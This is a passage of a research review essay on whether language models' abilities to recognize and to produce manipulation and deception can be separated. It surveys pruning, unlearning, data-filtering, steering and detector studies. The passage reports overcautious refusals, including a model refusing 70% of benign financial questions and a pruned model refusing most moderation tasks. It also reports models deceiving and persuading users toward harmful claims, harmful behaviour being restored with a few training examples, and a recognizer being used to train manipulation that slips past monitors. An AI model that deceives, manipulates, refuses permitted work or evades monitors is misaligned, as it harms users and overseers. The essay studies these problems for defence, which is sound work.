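Fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples largely restored the pruned models' production of harmful content. Thirty examples can't teach a model everything it needs to produce malware, hate speech and other harmful content, so most of that knowledge must have remained after pruning. The recovery was incomplete, though, and some responses had the form of a harmful answer but little useful content. When asked for a tool to generate fake reviews, the intact Llama listed features and supported websites after the same fine-tuning, while the pruned one wrote a one-sentence description. The automated classifier gave the two responses similar scores, 0.95 and 0.81.

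The deletion also affected harmless requests that resemble the ones models refuse. Llama's refusal rate on ordinary questions about financial advice rose from 2% to 70%. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model still answered nearly all of them, but it now began 73% of its answers with an apology. This side effect did not show up on standard benchmarks, although they showed a decline in following instructions. A similar deletion aimed at manipulation might make a model refuse to write honest advertisements or fundraising letters.

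### Removing deception

*Can LLMs Lie?* tried to remove deception itself by switching off attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The researchers told Llama 3.1 8B to lie in answer to questions it could normally answer correctly. Switching off 12 of its 1,024 heads reduced its false answers to about the rate of mistakes it makes when answering honestly. When asked to make up an answer about who Jeff Bezos is, the intact model called him a line cook from New Orleans, but with 20 heads off it correctly said that he founded Amazon.

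This may show only that the model stopped following the instruction to lie. Before the reply begins, the model gathers information from the question and from words such as "lie", and blocking access to those words also disrupted lying. The 12 heads may therefore carry the instruction rather than the skill of inventing a plausible falsehood. Testing whether the altered model still follows other unusual instructions, such as answering in rhyme, would help distinguish these possibilities. *Can LLMs Lie?* also doesn't test whether the altered model still recognizes other people's lies.

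Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, tested models in five settings where deception helped the model but it was not told to deceive: playing a card game with bluffing, guiding someone through a maze, selling cars, recommending investments and negotiating job offers. They stopped the model's reasoning after various sentences, sampled 50 continuations from each point, and measured the share that ended in deception. They looked for a single sentence that raised this share by more than 30 percentage points, which they treated as the moment when the model commits to deceiving.

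They then replaced the activations of selected heads during that sentence with activations from an honest continuation. The heads made up 0.8% to 8.3% of the total, depending on the model, and the researchers had chosen them using only the card game. In the other four settings, the replacement reduced the average probability of each word in the deceptive sentence by 31% to 77%. Replacing activations in random heads had a much smaller effect, usually below 15%.

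The transfer from a card game to car sales suggests that different kinds of deception share some components. But activations from an honest sentence also contain information about what that sentence says, and this information would make any other sentence less probable. Swapping activations between two different honest sentences would show how much of the effect this explains. The labels are also rough, because any move off the shortest path through the maze counted as deceptive. When the researchers steered one model away from deception using the same heads, the share of deceptive outcomes fell only from 63% to 52%, and they didn't test recognition.

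Two related experiments studied sycophancy and resistance to manipulation, rather than the ability to recognize or produce manipulation. In *A Few Bad Neurons*, O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026) reduced sycophancy in two Gemma models by retraining only the 3% of neurons that best predicted it. Neurons that a probe uses to detect a behaviour can therefore also help to control it, though retraining them doesn't show that they originally caused it. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) found a small set of attention heads that determines whether persuasion makes a model abandon a correct answer.

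Training can remove deceptive behaviour almost entirely without deleting anything. In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, Tang and Khanna (2026) studied two reasoning models that knew the right answer to a question but gave a wrong one under pressure, usually from instructions to agree with the user. They trained each model to keep its honest answer under this pressure. On new questions, deception fell from 50.4% to 2.5% in one model and from 66.6% to 1.0% in the other.

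A simpler version of the training was just as effective against deception but taught the models to ignore their instructions in general. Before the training, they kept 27 or 28 of 30 harmless secrets, such as a surprise. Afterward, they kept only 2. Tang and Khanna avoided this by having the model note the pressure in its reasoning before answering honestly, and by including harmless instructions in the training. Their final models kept 28 and 25 of the 30 secrets.

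The deceptive behaviour was still easy to restore. Ten further training steps on deceptive answers raised its frequency from 3% to 59% in one model and from 7% to 79% in the other, by an automated count that runs somewhat high. The same kind of training was worse at making the original models deceive on questions they had previously answered honestly, which suggests that the altered models kept much of what they needed to deceive. In a version trained with the simpler method, probes could still detect the pressure in the activations, so the model still represented the situation that used to trigger deception but no longer deceived in response. Tang and Khanna didn't report whether their models could still catch lies in other people's messages.

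### Does manipulation have weights of its own?

Nobody seems to have independently replicated Orgad and colleagues' experiment or run it on manipulation alone. Two of the four published examples of the pruned models' responses involve manipulation. One request was for a guide to manipulating a vulnerable person into self-harm, and the other was for help with spreading misinformation through a fake news account. The intact models wrote step-by-step guides, while the pruned ones produced repetitive or meaningless text. These examples are hand-picked, and both requests concern subjects that models learn to refuse.

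Much manipulation doesn't involve a forbidden subject. The sofa message uses the same words whether the deadline is real or invented, so the weights needed to write it are largely the same in both cases. If researchers scored false deadlines as the harmful responses and honest sales messages as the ordinary tasks, subtracting the weights used for ordinary tasks would remove most of the weights on the harmful list. Any that remained would have to make the message more probable when the shop's price is not going to rise. Tang and Khanna make a similar point about deception, which they describe as a link between a context and a behaviour, with no particular text to remove.

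Another reason for doubt is that production may become separable only where alignment training has taught models to refuse. If so, blackmail and obvious scams may be removable, but guilt trips and false deadlines may remain inseparable from ordinary persuasion. The weights for harmful responses also don't control every kind of bad behaviour. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad advice, such as risky investments, can make it give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. Deleting the harmful-response weights before fine-tuning didn't consistently prevent this, but deleting weights chosen for this problem did.

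Even if a model's ability to write false deadlines were successfully deleted, a fraudster might still be able to get one. The fraudster could tell the model that the price really will rise at midnight and get the same message, unless the model had also lost the ability to write about real deadlines. Deletion may work better for guilt trips and threats, because they depend less on facts that the user can misstate.

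## Does training on one side change the other?

Developers usually change a model by choosing the text it learns from, and rarely by deleting weights. The model first learns to predict huge amounts of text from websites and books, which is called pretraining, and is then fine-tuned on smaller sets of examples. Training a model only to recognize manipulation, or only to produce it, could also change the other ability. Some of the most detailed measurements come from experiments that varied the amount of toxic text in pretraining. They cover obscenity, insults and threats, of which only threats count as manipulation.

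### Removing toxic text from pretraining

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models with 1.5 billion weights each, which is tiny by current standards. For some models, they first removed every document that the automated tool Perspective scored above a toxicity threshold. To measure recognition, they fine-tuned each model on labelled examples of offensive text and computed its AUROC on four test sets. To measure production, they had each model continue a range of prompts without fine-tuning and used Perspective to count the toxic continuations.

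The table shows the results for C4, a large collection of web pages, compared with a model trained on all of it:

| Documents removed | Text kept | Recognition | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| The least toxic | 92% | +1.4% | +15.6% |
| Toxicity above 0.9 | 95% | −0.9% | −9.0% |
| Toxicity above 0.7 | 86% | −1.6% | −23.8% |
| Toxicity above 0.5 | 76% | −1.8% | −35.0% |
| Toxicity above 0.3 | 61% | −5.2% | −52.1% |

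Filtering the training data reduced both recognition and production, but it reduced production much more. The strictest filter halved the production of toxic text, while the average AUROC for recognition fell from 0.889 to 0.843. Guessing would score 0.5, so recognition lost about 12% of its advantage over guessing. On a second dataset, the Pile, the same filter lowered recognition by 2.7% and production by 31.1%.

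The fine-tuning probably hid some of the damage to recognition, because each model could learn from the labelled examples what the filter had removed from its training data. But some of the damage may have nothing to do with toxicity, since average scores on question answering also fell, by 2.0% with the 0.5 threshold and 2.7% with the 0.3 threshold. The scores aren't directly comparable, but only the strictest filter seems to have hurt recognition much more than it hurt question answering.

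Longpre and colleagues also tried a quality filter, which kept documents that resembled Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. Production of toxic text rose by 7.3% to 11.1%. Recognition of toxic text also rose, by 1.1% to 1.8% at the three stricter thresholds, and barely changed at the mildest. (One caption describes this as a decrease, but the numbers under it show an increase.) The strictest filter improved recognition even though it discarded more than half of the text, so training on less text doesn't necessarily make a model worse at recognizing toxicity.

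The rise in production is uncertain because the paper gives two different sets of results for the model trained on all of C4. Measured against the other set, the quality filter raised production by only about 3% to 6%, though the gain in recognition hardly changes. Removing the highest-quality documents also raised production, by 9.7%, so it is hard to attribute the rise to quality itself.

In these experiments, changing a model's training data mostly moved recognition and production in the same direction. The Bayes argument predicts this, since a model trained on fewer insults learns less about how people who insult others write. Longpre and colleagues recommend that developers who care about recognition keep toxic text in the pretraining data and reduce toxic output later.

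A similar filter for manipulation would be harder to build. Perspective can score a page by its wording, but a false deadline can be worded the same way as a real one. The filter might also remove articles that warn people about scams, since these articles often quote the scams. The training data would then lose text that teaches recognition but keep many false deadlines from shops' websites.

### Adding toxic text

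In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) included toxic text in a model's training data and then tested whether they could make the model less toxic afterwards. One reason was the finding that preference training had left GPT-2's toxic weights in place. They argued that if later training can't remove what a model knows about toxicity, it may be better for the model to know it well.

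They pretrained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, on a fixed amount of text from C4. They added posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse, in amounts ranging from 0% to 25%, and trained two models at each level.

Models trained on more 4chan text were better at labelling hateful statements from a test set called ToxiGen. Li and colleagues also trained a toxicity probe on each attention head. The probes' average accuracy was only about 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points higher in the model trained on 25% 4chan text than in the model trained on none. But more heads had very accurate probes, and the researchers used these heads for steering.

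They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and measure the toxicity of replies to ToxiGen prompts:

| Treatment | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |

The model trained on 4chan started out more toxic than the other model and ended up less toxic under every treatment, but strong steering damaged it more. Its loss on ordinary text (lower is better) rose to 3.23, compared with 2.88 for the other model. A fairer comparison uses steering strengths that do similar damage. With medium steering, the 4chan model had a loss of 2.85 and a toxicity score of 8.2, still far below the other model's 19.8 under strong steering. But on a second set of prompts, the same comparison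 gave 14.3 for the 4chan model and 13.3 for the other, so the advantage disappeared. With weak steering, which did little damage to either model, the 4chan model was less toxic on both sets.

When 4chan text made up more than 10% of the training data, the steered models became more toxic again, although they remained less toxic than the model trained without any.

Li and colleagues explain the benefit by what they call entanglement. If vᵢ is the direction for one concept, scaled to length one, its entanglement is

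Eᵢ = the largest value of |vᵢ·vⱼ| over all other concepts j.

A model that has read little toxic text may store toxicity in nearly the same direction as something unrelated. Steering against toxicity then also damages the unrelated concept. The researchers demonstrated this in a toy network that had to fit 12 patterns into four dimensions. Patterns that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the others, and became less entangled as the researchers added examples of them. In Olmo, they measured probe accuracy rather than entanglement, so the explanation is plausible but unconfirmed for that model.

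These results suggest a way to get a model that recognizes toxic text but seldom writes it. Pretraining on toxic text improves both abilities, and later training or steering lowers production. But Li and colleagues measured recognition only before the steering or preference training, which could have damaged it. These treatments also seem to have changed the models' tendency to write toxic text more than their ability to write it. Even with strong steering, automatically generated attack prompts got harmful replies from the 4chan model in 38.5% of 200 attempts and from the other model in 46%, a difference that could be due to chance.

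### Training a model to persuade

Fine-tuning can target production more directly. For example, a company might train a model on good sales arguments without intending to make it manipulative. *Emergent Persuasion* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model trained on harmless persuasion would also start to persuade people of harmful things.

They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on about 1,000 persuasive arguments for 56 uncontroversial claims. The original collection included 280 arguments that used false information, and the researchers removed these so that they would not be training the model to deceive. They then had simulated users express doubt about a variety of other claims. Nothing in the instructions told the model to persuade anyone. Another model judged whether its first reply tried to win the user over to the claim:

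| Kind of claim | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless opinion | 59% | 72% |
| Conspiracy theory | 23% | 59% |
| Weakening human control over AI | 25% | 33% |
| Controversial | 78% | 77% |
| Plainly harmful | 0% | 4% |

In one of the plainly harmful cases, the claim was that the user should kidnap and torture someone's relative. The user called this wrong. The original model agreed, but the fine-tuned model disagreed and suggested that such measures might sometimes be necessary to prevent greater harm.

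The large rise for conspiracy theories is the most convincing part of the result. The rise from 0% to 4% for plainly harmful claims comes from only a few replies by one model, trained once. Every simulated user rejected the claim at the start, so a model that had only learned to contradict people would also score higher. Testing the model on users who already believe the conspiracy theory would show whether it argues for the theory or just contradicts the user.

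The experiment measured persuasion, and a one-sided argument isn't necessarily manipulative. It measured how often the model tried to persuade, without testing whether anyone would have changed their mind, so it shows a change in propensity that spread from harmless subjects to some harmful ones. When Chang and colleagues instead steered the original model by pushing its activations along directions for evil, sycophancy, hallucination and persuasion itself, its attempts to persuade changed little.

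Fine-tuning on openly malicious replies had a much stronger effect. The model then argued for 82% of the plainly harmful claims and 70% of the conspiracy theories, while its attempts to persuade people of harmless facts fell from 91% to 6%.

Chang and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning made the models better or worse at recognizing persuasion. The pretraining experiments suggest that a model learns to recognize what it has read a lot of, so fine-tuning on one-sided arguments might improve recognition. But fine-tuning also presents those arguments as the right way to answer, which might make a model less likely to label them as persuasion. An easy way to find out would be to have the original and fine-tuned models label the same set of persuasive and neutral texts.

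### Training a model to detect deception

A moderation team has the opposite worry, that a model trained to catch manipulators will learn their methods. In *AVCORP*, Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained such a detector on Avalon, a social deduction game in which a hidden evil team tries to sabotage a series of quests. Their version has three good players and two evil ones, and one of the good players, the investigator, has to name the evil pair.

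The training data comes from 250 games written by language models. Most remarks carry one of 37 labels, which range from sharing evidence honestly to cherry-picking, gaslighting and outright lying. For each round, the data also contains the investigator's reasoning about every other player. The reasoning covers the case for and against the player being evil, a level of suspicion, what the player believes and, for strong suspects, what the player wants the investigator to believe.

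The researchers trained Qwen3 8B to write this reasoning and, in some versions, the tactic labels as well. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward based partly on naming the right players. The best detector named exactly the two evil players in 18 of 25 new games, compared with 12 before training. Claude Opus 5.5 also got 18, and GPT-5.6 Sol got 16. With so few games, even the gap between 18 and 12 could be luck, but all eight trained detectors had a higher F1 than the untrained model.

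The improvement carried over only partly to 20 games played by people. The best detector's F1 over all rounds rose from 0.43 to 0.58. In its final verdict, it named exactly the right players in 7 of the 20 games, up from 4. On average, versions trained without the tactic labels did no better on the final verdict than the untrained model.

Saad and colleagues acknowledge that a model could learn to imitate the deceptive remarks in their data, but they argue that the investigator's reasoning is safe because it never takes an evil player's point of view. That may be too optimistic, because in their published example the investigator infers that a suspect expects ambiguity to delay an accusation. A model that learns to write such sentences is practising how deceivers plan, even if it writes them as the investigator. Wright and colleagues found that people who are good at detecting lies also tend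 to be good liars.

The main results include no game in which a trained detector plays for the evil team. Such games would show whether the training had made the model better at deceiving, but not whether it had made the model more likely to deceive. Testing that would require a situation in which deception is useful but nobody has asked for it, such as the car sales and job negotiations in Merrill and Srivastava's experiments.

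### Training that ties judging to writing

Some researchers train models to close the generator-validator gap, so that a model's judging and writing agree. Their experiments covered word meanings, trivia, programming and instruction following, but not manipulation.

Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RankAlign*, mainly trained models to bring their judgements into line with their answers. The method takes two pairs of a question and an answer. Let w be the pair whose answer the model is more likely to give, and l the other pair. The loss is

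L = −ln σ(β[ln p(yes | w) − ln p(yes | l)]),

where p(yes) is the probability that the model calls the answer correct, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and β sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences. Suppose β is 1 and the model says "yes" with probability 0.5 for w and 0.8 for l. The loss is then −ln(0.5/1.3) = 0.96. If training changes the probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2, the loss falls to 0.22.

RankAlign raised the correlation between the two sets of scores by an average of 31.8 points on a scale where 100 is perfect. In Gemma 2 2B, the correlation rose from 76 to 94 on questions about categories, such as whether a poodle is a mammal.

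The loss depends only on the probability of "yes", so this experiment trains a model's judgement and tests what happens to its answers. Gemma's answers sometimes got much worse. On trivia questions, the first token of the right answer was among the model's 100 most probable tokens 89% of the time before the training and 45% afterwards. Two Llama models' answers to the same questions hardly changed. Gemma may have declined because the training made it more likely to say "yes" to everything, including questions that ask for a name. If so, the decline comes from crude training and is little evidence of how judging and answering are connected.

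RankAlign also has a reverse version that trains the model's answers to follow its judgements. This closed the gap less well. The correlation rose to 87 on the category questions but fell from 58 to 47 on a test of synonyms. The researchers suspect that the probabilities a model gives its answers are better calibrated than its judgements, which would make them a better training target.

The more recent paper by Rodriguez and colleagues, which derived the relation between judging and writing in an ideal agent, made this reverse direction work better. Their method, FLORA, gives each answer y the score

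s(y) = ln G(y) − ln G′(y),

where G and G′ are again the answer's probabilities when the prompt asks for a correct and for an incorrect answer. One version replaces G′ with the answer's probability without any prompt, which also corrects for rarity. If the model judges y⁺ more likely to be correct than y⁻, the loss is

L = −ln σ(s(y⁺) − s(y⁻)).

The training lowers this loss by making y⁺ more probable relative to y⁻. It also includes ordinary training on examples with known labels.

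FLORA made Gemma 4 31B's scores better at separating working programs from faulty ones, raising their AUROC from 0.73 to 0.94. The correlation between the model's scores and its judgements rose from 0.22 to 0.76. The judgements' accuracy on programming also rose, by 14 to 17 percentage points in the two models tested. Training on the labelled examples alone brought the AUROC to 0.85, so roughly half of the AUROC gain came from the labels. Rodriguez and colleagues also measured how models ranked a fixed set of answers, but they did not show that the answers a model writes get better.

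A developer could use the same method against manipulation by treating honest messages as the correct answers. The model would become less likely to write whatever it judged manipulative. It would keep its ability to recognize manipulation, as developers want, but its mistakes in judgement would carry over into its writing. GPT-4.1 Mini, for example, missed most of the subtle rewrites of news articles in Modzelewski and colleagues' tests. A model trained on such judgements might learn to replace crude manipulation with subtle manipulation.

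### Making a model treat others like itself

Self-other overlap fine-tuning tries to reduce deception without training on honest or dishonest replies. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, took the idea from research on empathy, which suggests that people who deceive and manipulate more readily have more distinct brain responses to their own pain and other people's. The method gives the model pairs of prompts that differ only in whom they are about. In one prompt, the model wants to steal an object and must suggest a room to itself. In the other, a burglar called Bob wants to steal it and the model must suggest a room to Bob. If a and b are the activations at one layer for the two prompts, each with n numbers, the loss is their mean squared difference:

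L = [(a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + … + (aₙ − bₙ)²] / n.

Lowering this loss makes the model process the prompt about Bob more like the prompt about itself. The hope is that a model that wouldn't mislead itself won't mislead Bob either.

In the test, the model is in a house with Bob, and both want the same expensive object. Only the model knows which room it is in. Bob asks, and the model deceives him if it points to the room with a cheap object instead. The fine-tuning greatly reduced such answers:

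| Model | Before | Told to be honest | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 100% | 9.4% |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100% | 100% | 2.7% |

The larger models also became honest in two new scenarios, a treasure hunt and an escape room, but Mistral still deceived Bob in 59% of the escape rooms and nearly all of the treasure hunts. These scenarios closely resemble the training prompts, in which someone wants an object and the model must suggest a room. The models may have learned to name the place that holds the wanted object, which would look like honesty here but would not stop them from writing a false deadline.

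To recognize a lie, a model has to track what someone else believes and wants, but this training deliberately blurs the model's distinction between itself and others. Carauleanu and colleagues tested part of this by describing a situation in which the model and Bob had seen the same object in different places, then asking where Bob thought it was. Mistral and Gemma still answered correctly every time, while CalmeRys fell from 100% to 95.2%. The fine-tuning also brought the two sets of activations closer together in CalmeRys than in the other models, relative to where they started. With only three models, this is at most weak evidence that stronger overlap makes a model worse at tracking others' beliefs.

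Recognizing that Bob is mistaken is easier than recognizing that he is lying. To recognize a lie, the model must work out that Bob believes one thing, says another and benefits if the model believes him. Bob doesn't lie to the model in any of the language-model scenarios. A model that treats Bob as it treats itself might assume that he is as honest as it has become, and so be easier to fool. A direct test would reverse the burglar scenario, so that Bob knows where the object is and the model has to decide whether to believe him.

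Some indirect evidence suggests that recognizing and producing manipulation need not change together. *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026) reports that safety training can change how readily a model attributes a mind to itself without a corresponding change in its ability to reason about other minds. But denying that it is conscious is very different from processing another person's goals as it would its own.

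### Which effects have researchers measured?

The pretraining experiments can't separate the effects of learning to write from those of learning to recognize, because the same toxic text teaches both. Fine-tuning can aim at one ability, which gives four possible measurements. For persuasion and deception, these experiments supply the following:

| | Effect on production | Effect on recognition |
|---|---|---|
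| Training aimed at production | Chang and colleagues: more attempts to persuade. Carauleanu and colleagues: fewer deceptive answers | No test of recognizing persuasion or lies, only of tracking Bob's beliefs |
| Training aimed at recognition | No test of whether detectors deceive better or more often | Saad and colleagues: better detection in Avalon |

Almost no studies train a model to recognize manipulation and then test whether it produces manipulation, or the reverse. Tang and Khanna's models almost stopped deceiving after fine-tuning, but they weren't tested on recognizing other people's lies. Outside manipulation, RankAlign measured how training a model's judgement affects its answers, and found a large effect in Gemma and a small one in Llama. Testing one fine-tuned model therefore wouldn't show what happens in others.

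## What follows for safety measures that target only one side?

Developers already use several measures that act on only one of the two abilities. Refusal training, weight deletion and data filters are meant to stop a model from manipulating people, while text classifiers, activation monitors and recognition training are meant to catch manipulation. Their side effects depend on how separable the abilities are:

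| Measure | If the abilities are separable | If they are shared |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model to refuse requests for manipulation | It still labels manipulation well | Its labels get worse too |
| Deleting weights used for writing | Writing fails and labelling survives | Both fail |
| Filtering the training data | Warnings about scams keep labelling intact without the scams themselves | Both get worse |
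| Using models as text classifiers | Writers may improve faster than classifiers | Classifiers improve as writers do |
| Monitoring activations | A probe trained on other people's messages misses the model's own manipulation | One probe works for both |
| Training a model to recognize manipulation | Only its labels improve | It also gets better at manipulating |

### Keeping a model from writing manipulation

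A model that refuses to write scams may still recognize them. Zhao and colleagues studied harmful requests in general and found that Qwen2 often represented a request as harmful even when persuasion had overcome its refusal. But refusal training often leaves the ability to write scams in place too. If neither ability has changed much, this apparent separation doesn't support either column of the table.

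To measure the skills that a model's refusals hide, developers have to test it with the refusals removed. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, calls for evaluators to use a version of the model that hardly ever refuses when they measure dangerous skills such as helping to make biological weapons. A test of manipulation would need the same precaution.

The evidence on weight deletion, again for harmful requests in general, suggests that recognition and production are partly separable. Orgad and colleagues nearly eliminated Llama's harmful responses while preserving most of its ability to recognize harmful requests, but training on 30 harmful examples largely restored the harmful responses. Deletion therefore protects more when the developer runs the model and controls any further training than when it publishes the weights.

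Data filters seem to act on something that recognition and production share, but production depends on it more. The strictest filter that Longpre and colleagues tried halved the production of toxic text and lowered recognition of it by about 5%. Even a small loss could matter to a bank that uses the filtered model to spot fraud.

A company can avoid some of these trade-offs by using two models. It can filter or prune its public chatbot and keep an unaltered model for moderation that outputs only verdicts. Whether the two capabilities are separable within one network then matters less than whether the moderation model can recognize manipulation written by other models. The trade-offs remain for open models, which people use for both chat and moderation, and for any model that has to notice manipulation in its own drafts.

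### How often is an alarm right?

Text classifiers would raise many false alarms even if recognition and production were completely separate, because most messages are honest. Suppose 1% of messages are manipulative, and a detector catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of honest messages. Out of 10,000 messages, it would flag 90 of the 100 manipulative ones and 495 of the 9,900 honest ones. Only about 15% of its 585 alarms would be correct.

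In general, if π is the share of messages that are manipulative,

precision = (share caught × π) / [share caught × π + false-alarm rate × (1 − π)].

If this detector's scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, its AUROC is about 0.98, which would look excellent in most papers. But for half of its alarms to be right, it would have to flag no more than 0.9% of honest messages while still catching 90% of manipulative messages.

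*Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) tested real detectors on "hidden intentions", its term for covert agendas in a model's replies. Two small models answered 4,000 prompts, with half of the replies given an agenda from one of ten categories. Several categories are clearly manipulation, such as emotional pressure, undisclosed advertising and invented consensus, but others, such as insecure code, are not necessarily manipulative.

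Simple classifiers trained on examples did badly. For several categories their F1 fell below 0.15 when the agenda appeared in a context they had not seen in training. The researchers then asked larger models to judge the replies without telling them which categories to look for. The last column below applies the formula to their average error rates, assuming that 1% of replies have a hidden agenda:

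| Judge | Hidden agendas missed | Clean replies flagged | Alarms that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 52% | 3% | 14% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 40% | 4% | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27% | 10% | 7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | 19% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2% | 66% | 1% |

Telling the judges which category to look for made them better at finding it. For example, o3 missed only 22% of cases. But it also flagged 10% of the clean replies, so only about 7% of its flags would be correct at the same prevalence.

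o3 and Claude Opus 4 have nearly the same d′, the measure from the human lie-detection games, although Srivastav and colleagues describe them as having opposite weaknesses. All five judges have a d′ between about 1.6 and 2.0, so they differ more in how readily they answer "yes" than in how well they tell the two kinds of reply apart. The newer GPT-5.4 is only slightly ahead of GPT-4.1 (1.9 and 1.7). Adjusting the threshold wouldn't help much either. With a d′ of 1.9 and normally distributed scores, a judge would have to miss almost nine in ten of the hidden agendas for half of its alarms to be right.

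This is some evidence that recognition doesn't automatically improve with general capability, although we would expect it to if recognizing and producing manipulation relied on exactly the same ability. But the experiment didn't measure how well the judges manipulate, and in Blood on the Clocktower, the models that lied best also tended to be best at beating liars.

Given the error rates, the collapse at low prevalence is simple arithmetic, but the 1% prevalence is an assumption. Srivastav and colleagues found all ten categories in real models' replies but deliberately didn't estimate how common they were. Manipulation may be much more common in some settings. In Akbulut and colleagues' study, 8.8% of Gemini's replies contained a manipulative cue when it had a hidden goal and an instruction not to deceive. At that rate, 63% of the alarms from the 90%-and-5% detector would be right. Some of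 the judges' false alarms were also reasonable, because a reply could contain an agenda from a category other than its labeled one. But the agendas were overt and fitted into a single reply, so real ones may be harder to catch.

A second check can make alarms more reliable. If an independent detector with the same error rates reviewed the 585 flagged messages, it would flag 81 of the manipulative ones and about 25 of the honest ones again, so 77% of the remaining alarms would be correct. Two language models are unlikely to make independent errors, though, since both could mistake the same honest but urgent message for manipulation.

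An auditor who wants to know whether a model manipulates people at all can count alarms across many messages instead of relying on any single one. Among 10,000 messages from an honest model, the detector would raise about 500 alarms, with a standard deviation of 22. A model that manipulates in 1% of its messages would produce about 585, almost four standard deviations more. The auditor must know the false-alarm rate very precisely, because an honest model whose style sets off the detector 6% of the time would produce 600 alarms. Srivastav and colleagues suggest such audits across many interactions as one of several layers of protection.

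### When a moderator's model refuses

Moderators have to show a model messages that safety training teaches it to avoid. A request to explain why a message is a guilt trip includes that message, so a model that reacts to the wording may refuse. Robinson and colleagues saw something similar when Grok 4.5 refused to look for a safe download among malicious websites, even though the task was to protect the user.

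Orgad and colleagues' pruned Qwen model refused 91% of questions about whether a request was harmful, although it could still recognize most harmful requests once the researchers bypassed the refusals. A moderation team would lose most of the help such a model could give. This is an extreme case and shouldn't be taken as typical of ordinary chatbots. The rate also covers harmful requests in general, not manipulation specifically.

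Much smaller refusal rates would still be a problem. Suppose the detector in the earlier example refuses to judge 30% of manipulative messages and 10% of honest ones (invented figures). If the moderators treat a refusal as "honest", they catch 63% of manipulative messages instead of 90%. If they treat it as an alarm, they catch 93%, but they also flag 14.5% of honest messages, and only 6% of the messages they flag are manipulative. If they send the refusals to human reviewers, the reviewers have to read about 10% of all messages, probably including the most upsetting ones.

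A developer may be able to recover the lost judgements from the model's activations, since Zhao and colleagues could read harmfulness separately from refusal. Outside moderators who receive only the model's text can't do this, so refusals mostly hinder people who use someone else's model to defend against manipulation. Developers could reduce this problem by including moderation tasks in safety training, so that the model learns to label scams on request but still refuses to write them.

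### Watching activations instead of text

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) described an activation monitor in large-scale use. Small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token it generates and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators. The system targets unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards, not the manipulation of customers or voters. It uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

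Separability would help a monitor for manipulation avoid false alarms. An assistant that helps a bank's fraud team reads scams all day, and the monitor would raise alarms constantly if the same signal appeared when the assistant read a scam and when it wrote one. Encouragingly, most translated lies didn't set off the probes that Gupta and colleagues tested. But separability also means that a developer can't rely on scams written by people to train the monitor and has to collect examples of the model itself manipulating someone. Probes also fail on new kinds of deception and raise false alarms on jokes and role-play. The evidence favours partly separate signals, though nearly all of it concerns lies and not pressure or guilt trips.

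Most of an activation monitor's alarms can also be false when the behavior it looks for is rare. The probe that Hollinsworth and colleagues used to catch models denying hidden goals flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials. If 1% of denials were lies, 24% of its alarms would be right. Checking every token creates more chances for a false alarm. A classifier that wrongly flags one token in 10,000 would raise at least one alarm in about 10% of honest replies of 1,000 tokens, if its errors were independent. Real errors tend to cluster, which lowers the figure.

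This is why the later stages matter. At OpenAI, a likely violation of a critical security boundary alerts several teams, who should pause the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This response is practical for rare security breaches, but not for every suspicious sentence in a chatbot's sales pitch.

### Can a better recognizer train a better manipulator?

If recognition and production rely on a shared ability, training a model to recognize manipulation could also make it better at manipulating. There is very little evidence either way, since Saad and colleagues' main results don't show how well their trained detectors deceive.

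A manipulation recognizer can be misused even if its ability to recognize manipulation is completely separate from any ability to produce it. Reinforcement learning needs a score for each piece of text, and a recognizer can supply scores to train another model without writing anything itself. A developer can use the scores to penalize manipulative replies, but someone else can use them to reward those replies.

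How much a manipulator would gain depends on what the recognizer measures. Training on a score for visible signs of manipulation would encourage messages full of false deadlines and guilt trips, which readers may also notice. Such a score is a poor measure of whether the messages work. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o's verdicts on conversations didn't correlate with how much people's beliefs had changed. A model that accurately predicted people's reactions would be a more dangerous training signal than one that labels tactics, but existing models predict those reactions poorly.

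A recognizer may help a model learn to avoid detection. A developer can cause this without bad intent, because penalizing whatever the recognizer flags also rewards manipulation that it misses. In its 2025 guidelines on prohibited AI practices, the European Commission notes the related problem that models trained on human feedback can learn manipulative techniques because these win approval. To see whether training has reduced manipulation or only hidden it, a developer needs a second recognizer that was not used in training, or a test of the effect on people.

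These risks don't make a strong case for keeping recognition research secret. Srivastav and colleagues produced the hidden agendas in their study by giving ordinary prompts to unmodified models, and they argue that withholding the analysis wouldn't prevent misuse. Restricting access is more justified for a recognizer that returns detailed scores and accepts unlimited queries than for one that gives moderators a yes-or-no answer.

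### What companies and laws measure

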